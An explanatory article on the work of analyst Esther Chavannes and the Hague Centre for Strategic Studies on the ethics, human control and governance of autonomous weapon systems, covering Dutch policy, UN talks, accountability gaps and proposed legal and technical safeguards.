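# Esther Chavannes on governing autonomous weapon systems and Dutch military AI

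## Esther Chavannes, her institute and the dispute over autonomous weapons

Esther Chavannes is a journalist and former strategic analyst who co-wrote two studies on autonomous weapons for Dutch policymakers, one on ethics in 2019 and one on regulation in 2020. At the time, she worked for The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a research institute whose largest clients include Dutch ministries. Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. States have discussed them at United Nations talks in Geneva since 2014. They disagree about whether the existing law of war can govern such weapons or whether a new treaty, perhaps a ban, is needed. Chavannes and her co-authors favoured relying on existing law, provided that states spell out what it requires and comply with it.

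### Career and publications

There is little public information about her career. *Esther Chavannes*, an undated profile on the website of the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), describes her as a journalist at the Dutch broadcaster KRO-NCRV who previously worked as an analyst at HCSS. It lists no degree and no years of employment, so her publications are the best guide to the timeline. The earliest one on the ICCT page is a co-written report on the links between crime and terrorism, dated 4 October 2018. Her HCSS work on military robots begins in September 2019, and in January 2021 HCSS listed her as a strategic analyst on its robotics team.

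*Towards Responsible Autonomy* (Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal, 2019) examined the ethics of military robots for the Netherlands Ministry of Defence. A few months later, *Governing autonomous weapon systems* (Chavannes, Klonowska and Sweijs, 2020) turned to law and regulation. The institute released this second report on 3 February 2020. According to the short notice that accompanied it, HCSS's *New paper* (2020), the main finding is that the current regime is sufficient but needs strengthening. *Robotic and Autonomous Systems in a Military Context* (Rademaker, Arkhipov-Goyal and colleagues, 2021) collected the five papers of a two-year HCSS project, with the ethics study as its second chapter. The governance report came out of a different contract and is not in that volume.

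### HCSS and its clients

HCSS calls itself a knowledge institute that conducts independent research. Its income comes from contract research, research grants and its own projects, and the six members of its management team own all the shares. Three of the six (Michel Rademaker, Frank Bekkers and Tim Sweijs) worked on the robotics project, and Sweijs also co-wrote the governance report.

HCSS's *Client Overview 2025* (2025) groups the institute's clients into bands by size. The Dutch ministries of Foreign Affairs and Defence are in the top band, €500,000 to €2 million, with the national police. The US Department of Defense is in the second band and Microsoft in the third. The two ministries were also at the top in HCSS's *Client Overview 2022* (2023). In May 2023 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* ran an article on the institute after journalists had asked whether it was independent and transparent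 enough. HCSS (2023) replied that the article contained untruths, that more than 95% of its research ends in public reports that name the client, and that it would now publish a client list every year.

Dutch ministries paid for both of Chavannes's studies. The Ministry of Defence alone financed the ethics study. The ministries of Foreign Affairs and Defence funded the governance report through PROGRESS, a framework agreement under which they jointly commission research. In the 2022–2023 parliamentary year, the government told the lower house of the Dutch parliament that the agreement was worth €2 million a year for four years. Each ministry paid half. HCSS received 40%, or €800,000 a year, and the Clingendael Institute, another think tank, received the remaining 60%. The terms may have been different in 2020.

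Both studies carry a disclaimer that the authors alone are responsible for the content and that the ministries do not endorse it. The ethics study's question still reflects the commission. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal looked for ethical ways to integrate robots into the Royal Netherlands Army, and they assumed that armies would keep adopting them. Their brief did not cover whether the army should have such machines at all. However, critics had some access to the work. The sounding board that steered the project included three people from PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that campaigns for a ban on "killer robots", alongside army officers, civil servants and an employee of the defence company Thales.

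### Robots, weapons and degrees of autonomy

Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal use the term robotic and autonomous systems (RAS) for any military machine with a robotic element, an autonomous element or both, whether it carries supplies, monitors a border or fires missiles. They estimated that only 30% of the roughly 500 such systems known to be in operation worldwide in 2019 were for the use of force, and 14% for offensive use.

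Autonomous weapon systems (AWS) are a narrower class within RAS. The two authors borrowed a definition that goes back to the US Department of Defense, under which such a weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. They sort machines by how much a person still handles of the OODA loop, the four steps of a military decision (observe, orient, decide and act). Under direct control, a human does all four, as with a small remote-controlled drone. A semi-autonomous system leaves some steps to people; one loitering munition, for instance, guides itself after a human has identified the target. A supervised autonomous system can run the whole loop while a person watches and may step in, and their example is the US Navy's defensive system Aegis. In a fully autonomous system, a human's only part is deciding to start it or shut it down.

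Chavannes uses a definition of AWS that includes supervised systems like Aegis. Rademaker and colleagues define a lethal autonomous weapon more narrowly, as one that people deploy knowing that they cannot stop the attack once it has begun, which would exclude Aegis. Their definition appears in the same volume that reprints the ethics study, which uses the wider one. In 2022 the Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer that states had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon system is or on where partial autonomy ends and full autonomy begins. A ban based on the wide definition would cover equipment that navies have relied on for decades, while a ban based on the narrow one might cover very little that exists.

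### The law that already applies

No treaty outlawed AWS by name when Chavannes wrote, but armies that use them must obey international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Chavannes and her colleagues single out four of its principles. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and to direct attacks only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage. Military necessity limits force to what a legitimate military purpose requires. The principle of humanity, which Chavannes and her colleagues equate with the Martens Clause, goes back to the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 and ties conduct in war to the dictates of the "public conscience".

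All four leave much to judgement, which makes them hard for machines to apply. A soldier deciding whether a person in a crowded city is a fighter has to consider what the person is doing, why, and how deeply they are involved in the hostilities. That assessment is hard to write into software. The Martens Clause is even less precise. As Chavannes and colleagues point out, a government can read it as nearly prohibiting AWS or as almost redundant, depending on its interests.

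Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also obliges states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful to use before it reaches the battlefield. Testers can assess an artillery shell by firing a number of them, but a weapon that relies on machine learning may do things in the field that no trial revealed. The army is then using a weapon that behaves differently from the one the review approved. Chavannes and colleagues add that the reviews are neither widespread nor transparent.

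States discuss possible new rules on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. Experts first met on the subject in 2014, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took over in 2017. By early 2020 Chavannes and colleagues thought the talks had stalled because key participants did not want to give up weapons they might later need and because states could not agree on what "meaningful human control" meant.

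The phrase "meaningful human control" has been the main frame of the Geneva debate. It means that people must keep enough understanding of a weapon, and enough influence over it, for its use of force to remain theirs. Rademaker and colleagues break it into at least three elements. People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They know enough about the goal, the weapon and the setting to keep the use of force lawful. The weapon is designed and tested for realistic conditions, and its users are properly trained. They concede that in many cases this description will not settle the matter. The official Dutch position is nonetheless that all weapons must remain under meaningful human control. Other governments have preferred "appropriate human control" or simply "human judgement". The choice of term matters because a state that promises only judgement commits itself to less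 about what its operators can do after launch.

### The Dutch advice of 2015

The Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) and the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law (CAVV) had advised the Dutch government on the standard several years before Chavannes took up the subject. In their joint advice of October 2015, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, they held that meaningful human control is always essential when armed forces deploy autonomous weapons, and that the international law on the use of force applies to these weapons as it does to others.

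The councils held that people have meaningful human control over a weapon if, before deployment, they choose the target, select the weapon and estimate the collateral damage (incidental harm to civilians). On this view, a weapon that nobody can call back may still be under meaningful human control if the people who sent it weighed these matters properly. This standard is workable for a planned strike on a fixed military site. It becomes less convincing the longer a weapon searches on its own, because the facts the planners weighed may no longer hold when it attacks.

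PAX rejected the advice on different grounds in November 2015. It argued that a machine should not make the decision over life and death, even if such weapons could one day comply with IHL, which PAX found unimaginable. This objection does not depend on how well the machine performs, so better sensors or software cannot answer it. The government told the Tweede Kamer that the legal discussion belonged first of all in the CCW, to which every NATO country is a party.

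The councils later took a stricter position. In AIV's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), they urged the Netherlands to advocate a ban on fully autonomous weapon systems and regulation of semi-autonomous ones. Both of Chavannes's studies predate this report, so the official advice available to her was the more permissive advice of 2015.

### Her own statements

Chavannes gave her personal views in an interview with the *Reformatorisch Dagblad*, a Protestant daily. HCSS reproduced long passages from the article, by Bart van den Dikkenberg, on its website. The interview probably dates from spring 2020, because the HCSS notice announces an upcoming podcast that came out on 3 May 2020. In that podcast, an episode of HCSS's *De Strateeg* on the Dutch station BNR Nieuwsradio, she discussed the ethics of military robots with Lieutenant Colonel Martijn Hädicke, who led the army's robotics project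 and whose job included talking to opponents of the technology.

Chavannes told the newspaper that there is really no human control any more if a person may only press a button in the last stage before an attack. The ethics study makes the same case against the "kill switch". She did not ask operators to follow every step of the computation, but they have to understand what the system will do within limits they have set beforehand. In her view, humans must keep control of the mission's goals and the framework for weighing them in order to act ethically and lawfully. Her position is close to the councils' position of 2015 but puts more weight on understanding the machine.

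She called the vagueness of the law of war both a curse and a blessing. States that want to violate it can easily invent a justification, such as military necessity. But because the rules name no particular technology, they also apply to any new weapon. The case for relying on existing law rests mainly on that flexibility, and others want a treaty largely because vague rules are easy to evade.

She was less certain about the moral question. She thought the debate comes down to whether only humans should ever decide over life and death, or whether it is more ethical to have fewer deaths in conflict zones, whoever or whatever carries out parts of the mission. PAX takes the first view, while Chavannes leaned towards the second. She said that leaving such decisions to a weapon could be justifiable as long as it acts predictably within ethical limits and international law.

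She then doubted that this would work in practice. People are inventive and adapt easily to changing circumstances, and she did not expect machines to become that creative any time soon. But a system that improvises well when the situation changes is, almost by definition, harder to predict, so more creative machines could make the predictability she required harder to achieve. She did not address this problem in the published passages, and it applies to anyone who would permit autonomous weapons on condition that they behave predictably.

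Her other reason for doubt was the principle of distinction. Western powers already have great difficulty telling a hospital from a building that terrorist fighters use as a base, she said, especially when the fighters exploit the confusion for propaganda. She thought an autonomous weapon was even less likely to manage it. Her example shows that the task is hard, but she offered no comparison of error rates, which would be needed to show that machines would do worse than people.

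She did see good uses for autonomous systems that do not fire weapons, such as recovering the wounded from a battlefield or gathering and analysing intelligence. She also thought the public was worrying about the wrong threat, since a Dutch citizen was far more likely to face a power cut or a hacked bank than an attack by an autonomous weapon. She did not expect well-functioning autonomous weapons soon, but that forecast does not rule out armies using them before they work well.

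## The 2019 study for the Dutch Ministry of Defence: where human control lies

Chavannes told the *Reformatorisch Dagblad* that operators must understand what a machine will do within limits they have set. She and Arkhipov-Goyal had already developed this idea at length in *Towards Responsible Autonomy*, published in September 2019. The study was part of a project for the Ministry of Defence on why, how and under what conditions armed forces should use robots.

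The two authors assumed that armies would keep adopting autonomous systems because rivals were building them, cheap hardware put them within reach of armed groups, and Western publics tolerated fewer casualties than before. In a short summary of the study, HCSS asked how countries can stay competitive without violating core ethical principles. The assumption that adoption will continue is safer for supply vehicles than for weapons. Dutch soldiers trained in Scotland in the summer of 2019 with two robotic ground vehicles meant for logistics, but buying such vehicles does not commit an army to machines that select targets.

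The study covers all kinds of military robots, partly because few of them attack anything. Its figure of 14% for offensive use is 45% of the 30% that were for the use of force. The underlying data, which Rademaker and colleagues published in the project's final volume, cover only 299 distinct systems, not 500. Many have several functions, and the researchers counted each function separately: 224 systems gather information, 126 provide support, 85 defend and 69 attack, which adds up to 504. The 14% is therefore a share of functions. Of the 299 systems, 69, or 23%, had an offensive role. (A factsheet in the same volume gives 9.5%, with no explanation for the difference.) The dataset also leaves out naval systems and whatever governments keep secret, and it includes some systems that were still in development. Most military robots had no offensive role, but the minority that did was larger than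 the study suggests.

### Three ways to locate control

Many people shape what a weapon does long before anyone launches it, so Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal thought it too narrow to concentrate on the operator at the moment of firing, as debates about human control usually do. They proposed three ways of finding out who controls what, and used a drone as their example.

One approach in the 2019 study is to follow a drone through the five stages of its life cycle: design, manufacturing, testing, operation and decommissioning. During design, future operators can help to set the requirements and shape the controls. While a contractor builds the drone, the army can check its factory settings. During testing, operators learn to predict its behaviour, and once it is in service, someone has to monitor every change, including routine maintenance. At the end, the army may sell the drone or its parts,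 and the buyer takes over the risks. This approach brings in people who never see the battlefield, such as programmers and procurement officers.

Another is to consider each of the drone's functions separately. Its sub-systems include flight controls, sensors, the payload (which may be a weapon) and mission management, and each can have a different degree of autonomy. An army could let the drone steer itself but leave the release of a missile to a person. Governments can then accept or reject autonomy for each function rather than for the whole machine.

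The last is to go through the OODA loop and ask which steps a person still handles. This brings in time, because armies try to complete the loop faster than their enemies, and advanced forces expect it to shrink to fractions of a second. Nobody can weigh an ethical question that quickly, so people have to settle such questions before deployment.

The three approaches depend on each other. The authors argue that nobody can confidently claim an operator has meaningful control at the "decide" step unless people also had control during design and testing and over the sub-systems that feed the decision. This casts doubt on their suggestion that armies can automate sensing, like movement, without major ethical concern. If the sensor software labels a lorry as a missile launcher, the person deciding whether to fire has false information.

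The framework also sets no threshold for how much human control is enough. It helps an army find the points where people could exercise control, so two governments could apply it carefully to the same drone and still disagree about whether to use it.

### Why a kill switch is not enough

Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal use "kill switch" for an arrangement in which the machine works out a course of action by itself and the operator can only accept or change it. They argue that a system that calculates faster than people can follow is not a tool always at its user's disposal, as people who find a kill switch sufficient assume. Whether an operator can step in depends on how fast the machine acts, what the operator knows, and how long the system takes to respond to a command. A switch can still end a malfunction that lasts long enough for someone to notice, but it may come too late to prevent the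 first shot.

Even when people have enough time, they may not use it, because they tend to trust a computer's output and stop looking for evidence against it, a habit known as automation bias. The study's example is the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian passenger jet in 1988 during a clash with Iranian forces in the Persian Gulf. The ship's Aegis system mistook the airliner for a fighter, and the crew, who were in the loop, fired without challenging it. But the authors trace the error to an operating setting that someone had selected wrongly beforehand, so bias may explain why nobody caught the mistake, but it did not cause it. Their other military case is about training. A US Patriot air-defence system shot down a British and an American fighter jet over Iraq, killing three aircrew, and its operators did not know the interface well enough to stop it.

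An operator's understanding can also go out of date. Software updates change how a machine behaves, and a system that learns in the field may change without an update. The study gives an example from civil aviation. Boeing moved the engines on its 737 MAX 8 and added an automated system to compensate for the effect on the plane's balance. According to the preliminary findings on two crashes, that system wrongly registered that the nose was too high and pushed it down. The manual had not told pilots enough about the change, and they failed to override the system in the short time they had. The MAX was a new model, not an update to planes already in service, but Boeing had presented it as so similar to earlier 737s that extensive retraining seemed unnecessary. An army could make the same mistake with a software patch.

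Retraining helps less when nobody can explain how the software reaches its conclusions, as is often the case with neural networks. The size of the software makes this worse. The F-35 fighter, for example, needs about 24 million lines of code. The authors considered it unrealistic to expect operators to understand such systems in detail. They suggested diagrams that summarise the code and let an operator follow the main steps, much as a driver can read the warning lights without knowing how the engine works. But a warning light only reports faults that engineers anticipated, and much of the worry about learning systems concerns unexpected behaviour. Software also tends to leave out whatever it cannot easily measure, such as body language, which matters a great deal if the person targeted is trying to surrender.

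### Four fictional missions

On 13 June 2019 the institute invited military, legal, technical and ethics experts to discuss these problems. They came from the ministry, the army, universities, the research organisation TNO, NGOs and companies. The organisers divided them into four groups, which all worked through the same four fictional scenarios.

"Killerbot" was the most controversial scenario. A Russian major is hunting a jihadi leader in uncharted and probably booby-trapped tunnels in Syria. He can send his men, or a small tracked robot that will shoot when it recognises the leader's face. Signals do not carry underground, so nobody can call the robot back. Some participants said "go for it", and others thought it was bound to fail. Most were somewhere in between, worried that the robot would fail to recognise a surrender or a human shield, but conceding that it was probably the most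 effective option and the least risky for the troops. One group would accept civilian deaths as a side effect of killing such an important target, but did not settle how many.

The robot's face recognition was 99.95% accurate in a safe test environment, and participants regarded the remaining 0.05% as a major issue. Its seriousness depends on the kind of error, which the scenario does not specify. If 0.05% is the chance that the software mistakes any given bystander for the target, a robot that scans 2,000 people will make 2,000 × 0.0005 = 1 false match on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With only 50 people in the tunnels, it drops to about 2.5%. If 0.05% is instead the chance that the robot fails to recognise the leader when it sees him, it would miss him about once in 2,000 encounters, and the major could not use the figure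 to judge the danger to bystanders. In either case, the robot could identify the right man and still shoot him unlawfully, because he had surrendered.

Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal took the discussion as a sign that people hold machines to higher standards than soldiers. That may be true, but the scenario gave no error rate for the soldiers, so the participants had nothing to compare the robot with.

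In "Testbed", the Dutch air force wants to test an armed drone for one day over a range on the island of Vlieland. If the test goes well, the government will finish its legislation and deploy its drones. The United States is pressing for speed, and a Dutch manufacturer hopes for a €2.5 billion deal. The participants wanted more testing, since a single exercise against a specially marked target reveals little about combat. They also wanted new tests after every software update. If testing remained limited, they thought the drone should fly only missions very similar to those it had already completed.

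All four groups rejected the weapon in the "Defend" scenario, in which Danish allies offer a swarm of laser-armed ground robots to guard a Dutch camp in the Central African Republic. The Dutch soldiers are exhausted, no civilians are in or near the camp, and the alternative, posting the soldiers outside the perimeter, is dangerous. But the deciding factor for the participants was that the Dutch do not know what would make the robots fire. Many preferred a semi-autonomous swarm working alongside soldiers. Participants disagreed about how well troops would have to know such a system. Some wanted years of training with it, while others would have relied on test reports and similar information from a trusted ally.

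In the scenario "Back to basic", NATO troops in a Baltic border city expect a devastating Russian air attack. They can set anti-aircraft guns to fire by themselves at opposing aircraft that cross the border, and NATO has told the Russian leadership so. The groups agreed that the guns should be put into operation, and one thought it would be unethical not to use them. But they worried about hitting a civilian plane or escalating the crisis. One group suggested that the system should first mark an intruder and fire only if it ignored the warning.

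Predictability, which the study emphasises, explains the different verdicts better than the guns' defensive purpose does, because the Danish swarm was defensive too. Everyone, including the enemy, knew what would trigger the guns. However, the two cases also differed in whether the targets were people or aircraft, who had built the system and how much time there was to react, and the session could not separate these factors. Air defence is also a surprising easy case, because the *Vincennes* and Patriot disasters both involved air-defence systems, and participants even brought up the *Vincennes*. The authors remark that the groups hardly touched on ethics in this scenario and kept comparing the guns with familiar systems such as Aegis and Israel's Iron Dome. Familiarity may have made the guns seem safer than they were.

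A session of this kind can reveal considerations that the literature has missed, as it did with the question of how to work with an ally's unfamiliar robots. It cannot measure opinion, because the organisers chose whom to invite and the study reports neither the number of participants nor a count of their votes. Judgements made in a meeting room also do not show what a commander would do under fire.

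### Two ideas of human dignity

The study discusses dignity through an example in which an autonomous system reduces the number of civilian deaths in a conflict from twenty to ten. One side holds that a machine killing ten people is still an affront to human dignity, since decisions over life and death belong to humans. The other holds that giving up a weapon that spares ten lives would be inhumane. Both sides accept the numbers, so better data on the weapon would not end the disagreement.

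Most of the other arguments do depend on facts. Opponents fear that governments will use force more readily when their own soldiers are safe. They also expect operators to kill more easily when they do not see their target's face. After the war, people who have lived under drones may not trust the army that sent them. Peacekeeping also requires personal relationships, which a robot cannot build. Supporters reply that machines do not get tired or angry and can follow a mission's rules of engagement consistently. An operator far from the fighting is under less stress and has more time to think. An enemy who knows how a defensive system will respond may also decide not to attack.

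Both sides can therefore use distance as an argument. Rademaker and colleagues cite a 2016 finding by Wolf and Zenko that drone strikes were about thirty times as likely to kill a civilian as strikes by crewed aircraft. This counts against the idea that remote operators make better decisions, although the two kinds of aircraft may have flown different missions. People piloted those drones, so the finding is not evidence about autonomy.

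The fear that these weapons will lower the threshold for war also complicates the example of the ten lives. If robots halve the civilian deaths in each operation but governments launch more than twice as many operations, more civilians will die overall. Whether these weapons save lives therefore depends on both the number of deaths per operation and the number of operations.

Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal set out the two positions without choosing between them. They did not yet need to choose, because they judged that no offensive autonomous weapon ready for deployment in 2019 could meet the demands of IHL in an attack. They called non-deployment a relatively easy conclusion. The argument that such weapons might be more humane was about future machines.

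### Why nobody may be to blame

If an autonomous weapon kills civilians unlawfully and nobody intended it, there may be no one to punish. The authors attribute this accountability gap to several features of the law and of modern weapons development.

War crimes generally require that a person acted intentionally or recklessly, and a machine has no intentions. Prosecutors could charge a programmer who deliberately misconfigured a weapon or an operator who used it recklessly, but not someone who made an honest mistake.

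Command responsibility looks more promising, because it makes commanders answerable for crimes that others commit. It applies only if the commander had effective control over the perpetrators and could actually prevent or punish the crime. A commander who could not have stopped the weapon will probably escape liability. The doctrine also assumes that some subordinate had criminal intent, which a robot cannot have. This has a perverse effect, because commanders who keep less control over a weapon are harder to convict for what it does.

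Supervisors also have an incentive not to intervene. An operator who overrides the machine and makes matters worse may have to answer for it, while one who does nothing can blame a technical fault. This is another reason to doubt the kill switch as a safeguard.

Finally, many people contribute to a military robot, including private contractors, who often work outside the military chain of command. When something goes wrong, each may have played only a small part. Blame for the 737 MAX crashes could similarly have fallen on Boeing's engineers and software developers, the airlines, the training organisations or the regulators.

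The gap mainly concerns individual guilt. States remain bound by IHL and have to review new weapons, although the authors found it unclear where a state's responsibility begins and ends during development. They considered remedies from civil law, including "war torts", but found none sufficient yet. In the meantime, they wanted the armed forces to assign responsibilities in advance at every stage of a weapon's life cycle. Their model was a "system of control" that Australia had presented in Geneva in March 2019, with checks on a weapon from design through to use. They found it useful but thought Australia had concluded too early that it solved the problem. Such a system makes it easier to find out who neglected a duty, but it does not make that negligence a war crime.

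### The recommendations and the 2021 volume

The study closes with seventeen recommendations. The guiding principle is "ethics by design", which means addressing ethical problems from the moment a use for the machine is chosen, not just at deployment. The army should involve operators in design and testing, and issue new training manuals after any update that substantially changes a system's behaviour. It should automate the less controversial functions first. Before every deployment, it should determine who controls which functions and who bears command responsibility. Contracts should state who is liable for accidents, and the ministry should tell the public more about its research and use of robots.

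Most of this would be sensible for any complicated machine, and an army could start on it without an international agreement. One recommendation is harder to reconcile with the rest of the study. The authors want manufacturers to program basic rules of engagement, with the principles of IHL built in, but they also write that combatants rarely match criteria that are easy to program. Software can enforce a ban on firing inside a marked zone, but recognising a civilian is far harder.

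The wider project drew on more than 200 people in six expert sessions. When Rademaker and colleagues brought its papers together in January 2021, they kept ethics by design and the early involvement of operators. Their synthesis reduced the life cycle from five stages to three (development, integration and use), dropping decommissioning as a separate stage, though the reprinted ethics chapter still includes it. That chapter lacks the passage on the kill switch, and its executive summary no longer calls for a culture of shared accountability, though the idea remains in the accompanying factsheet. These omissions may not reflect a change of mind, because the reprint has an unfinished footnote and rougher wording in places, as if it came from an earlier draft.

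The synthesis is more critical of existing law than the previous year's governance report, which found the current regime sufficient if strengthened. Bianca Torossian and Michel Rademaker, who wrote the synthesis, call current rules "most probably, insufficient" for autonomous weapons. They doubt that states can agree on a binding treaty and prefer codes of conduct and other voluntary measures. The two positions are closer in practice than they sound, because Torossian and Rademaker ask, at minimum, for a refinement of existing regulation.

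## The report on governing autonomous weapons: existing law at every stage

The ethics study advised the Dutch army on its own machines. Five months later, in *Governing autonomous weapon systems*, Chavannes and colleagues asked how governments could regulate autonomous weapons everywhere, including in countries reluctant to accept limits.

They started from the deadlock in Geneva over the meaning of human control and the major powers' reluctance to bind themselves. China supported a ban on using such weapons but refused to curb research and development. Russia's chief of staff had expressed interest in a robotised unit, and the United States argued that autonomy could reduce harm to civilians. Smaller states that could not compete militarily wanted stricter rules. Technology companies worried about their reputations but also earned money from AI with both civilian and military uses. In September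 2019 France and Germany invited other states to endorse eleven guiding principles from the GGE. The authors thought such principles attractive to advanced militaries because they address some ethical concerns without stopping development.

A better definition of human control might help states that misunderstand each other, but it will not persuade a state that understands the proposal and does not want it. It may even make agreement harder, because everyone can sign a vague phrase. The three authors suggested that human control should perhaps not be the only frame for the talks. They searched the literature for other proposals and sorted them into frameworks, legal measures and technical measures, most of which governments could combine.

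### Human control and Australia's alternative

Chavannes and colleagues expected any agreement on human control to take the form of "if–then" rules, which would set the human involvement required for each degree of machine control. One such rule might be that if the weapon chooses its own targets, then an operator must be able to abort the attack. States could put such rules in a new protocol to the CCW.

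The report compares what four organisations mean by the phrase and finds three common elements: how the system functions, how well people understand it, and how much they know about the situation. The organisations disagree about what these elements require. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control wants full awareness of the target area at the time of a specific attack, which would rule out a weapon that searches for targets for hours out of sight. Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty provision, asks for a clear military objective and a definition of possible unintended consequences, which planners could supply before launch. Like the ethics study, the report cautions that automation bias and lack of time can reduce control to mere oversight.

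Australia objected that the phrase did not cover the many practical controls that armed forces already use. It proposed a "system of control" instead, defining control as the processes a state uses to achieve its intended military effect while complying with its legal obligations and policy. The governance report's version has eight phases, from the legal and policy framework to the final use of force, and each can have its own checks and responsible people.

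Sanders (2024), in *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI*, explains the idea with a rifle. Before a soldier fires it, a government has decided to buy it, testers have confirmed that it works as expected and meets legal standards, instructors have trained the soldier, and commanders have limited when and how soldiers may shoot. Sanders counts nine stages, with an evaluation after each action that feeds back into the other stages. An autonomous weapon would pass through similar checks. For example, if it could not assess proportionality in some kinds of attack, programmers or commanders could block it from carrying out those attacks.

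On this view, a weapon could lawfully kill with no human involvement after the decision to deploy it, as long as the earlier controls were good enough. This is a much weaker sense of control than the Robot Arms Control committee's. Australia's system treats the last moments before an attack as one part of a longer process, so it does not bring the two sides closer to agreement about those moments.

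Chavannes and colleagues named no drawback of the Australian model, although Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal had asked in their 2019 study whether states could control private manufacturers that closely, and what would have to change once weapons learn for themselves. Sanders also objects that the model largely describes how a modern military already buys and uses weapons, so an army could adopt it without doing anything new. Sanders adds that when so many people share responsibility, each may assume that someone else is ensuring legal compliance.

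Australia has since dealt with part of the second objection. Devitt and Copeland noted in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (2021) that the country had not adopted an AI governance framework specifically for defence. Under the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), a named Accountable Officer answers for an AI system at each stage of its life. Officers must document every handover and tell their successor about the system's risks and limitations. They remain accountable for their earlier decisions and for any tasks they delegate. This makes it much harder to lose track of who was in charge. The policy requires systems to "perform reliably", but it does not say how reliable a weapon must be, and Sanders had identified such standards as the missing part.

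### Legal routes

A total ban would remove several problems at once, including the question of who is criminally responsible for what a machine does. Chavannes and colleagues recorded the objections that a ban needs wide agreement on a new treaty and that machines might one day make more accurate and more lawful targeting decisions than people. They also noted that the idea had recently become less prominent in the GGE.

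States can improve Article 36 reviews without a new treaty, because the obligation to conduct them already exists. A review also covers all of a state's relevant international obligations and can catch biased or faulty software during design. But only a few states have written the procedure into domestic rules, such as military manuals. The Netherlands is one of them, and even it struggled to adapt the procedure to AWS. The authors blamed a lack of political will and guidance. They overstated the lack of guidance when they wrote that the International Committee of the Red Cross provides no guidelines, since their own bibliography includes a 2006 Red Cross text on how to review new weapons. Reviewers did lack guidance for software whose behaviour is hard to predict.

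Other proposals concern what happens after an autonomous weapon causes harm. In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Rebecca Crootof argued that a successful ban was unlikely and that states should be liable for the serious violations of IHL that their autonomous weapons cause. A tort is a civil wrong. For example, a driver who accidentally reverses into another car has committed no crime but still has to pay for the damage. In the version Chavannes and colleagues describe, states would be strictly liable for fully autonomous lethal weapons, meaning they would pay even if nobody was at fault. For semi-autonomous and non-lethal systems, the victim would have to show negligence.

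War torts avoid the problem of criminal intent and do not hinder innovation. They apply only after harm has occurred, although the prospect of paying might make planners more careful. The main difficulty is that no international system exists for such claims. In 2019 Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal found it hard to imagine a regime in which people could in effect sue states over unpredictable machines. Suing the manufacturer may not work either. Citing American court cases, they noted that a manufacturer escapes liability if the system met the buyer's legal conditions at the time of the order.

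Legal personhood would give the weapon a legal status somewhat like a company's. The European Parliament had suggested "electronic personhood" for civilian robots, mainly so that an injured person could claim compensation by proving that the robot's behaviour caused the damage. Chavannes and colleagues pointed out that the comparison is imperfect, because an autonomous weapon, unlike a company, can act without people acting for it. States would also have to pass new legislation. A more basic difficulty is that a weapon owns nothing, so somebody else would have to pay its debts. If the state paid, war torts would achieve the same result without treating the weapon as a person.

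Contracts can regulate private firms that international law does not reach directly. A ministry can require a supplier to respect IHL and refuse to pay if it does not. The model is the Montreux Document, which sets out states' obligations regarding private military and security companies in war zones. The report warns that the dry language of contract law could make it easier to trivialise or deny war crimes, since a grave violation becomes a breach of contract. The 2019 study also objects that a supplier owes only what the contract specifies, while IHL often requires people to look beyond what is on paper.

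### Technical safeguards

The technical proposals are meant to build legal and ethical requirements into the weapon or into the way its makers work. Codes of conduct would set out what the law and the mission require of the part of the system each engineer works on. They could, for example, require a team to check its training data for flaws. According to Chavannes and colleagues, existing codes are often unclear about engineers' duties when the product acts by itself.

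Explainable AI is software that at least partly explains to its operator how it reached a result. The authors give the example of a facial recognition program that reports with 99.9% certainty that an object "looks like a face". They saw the obstacles as technical difficulty and the need for defence ministries to set formal requirements. An explanation like the one in their example may be of limited use, because the percentage shows how confident the program is but not why, and has no bearing on whether the person is a lawful target.

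Another proposal is to give the weapon goals that it can never change, so that people always decide what it pursues. The report connects this with "orthogonality", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It describes researchers as "applying" the principle, but the principle is more a warning than a method, because it implies that a more intelligent weapon will not acquire better goals by itself. Fixing the goals prevents the weapon from rewriting them, but if people made a mistake when they wrote the goals, the weapon will pursue the mistaken goals.

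The "ethical governor" is a separate program that checks the weapon's decisions in two steps. It first checks whether an attack would meet the requirements of IHL. If it would, the program then checks whether the attack follows from the weapon's orders. If the attack fails either check, the weapon cannot lock on to the target. Supporters argue that such a program could become better than people at judging a machine's decisions, because it works at the machine's speed. Chavannes and colleagues point to the familiar difficulty of turning open-ended legal principles into code. A governor that relies on the same sensors as the weapon would also be affected by their errors.

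The three authors argued that technical measures work only in a political and professional culture that takes the underlying principles seriously.

### One drone through four stages

Chavannes and colleagues placed the proposals along a life cycle of production, proliferation, deployment and use to see what they leave uncovered. They marked where each proposal certainly applies and where it only might. They found an apparent gap at proliferation, the spread of weapons and their components to new owners.

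Suppose a Dutch company builds a small drone that searches an area for armoured vehicles and attacks them without human approval.

During production, the Ministry of Defence has the most influence. It writes international humanitarian law into the contract. The company's code of conduct requires engineers to test the software on tractors and ambulances, and government lawyers carry out an Article 36 review.

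Then the company sells the same airframe abroad for surveying crops, and a foreign buyer gets the recognition software separately through a cloud service. Neither product is obviously a weapon, but combining them makes one. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, participating states keep a common list of goods for export control, including goods with both civilian and military uses. They would have to keep adjusting the list to catch such combinations, and they share information voluntarily. The foreign copy may reach a battlefield without anyone having reviewed it as a weapon.

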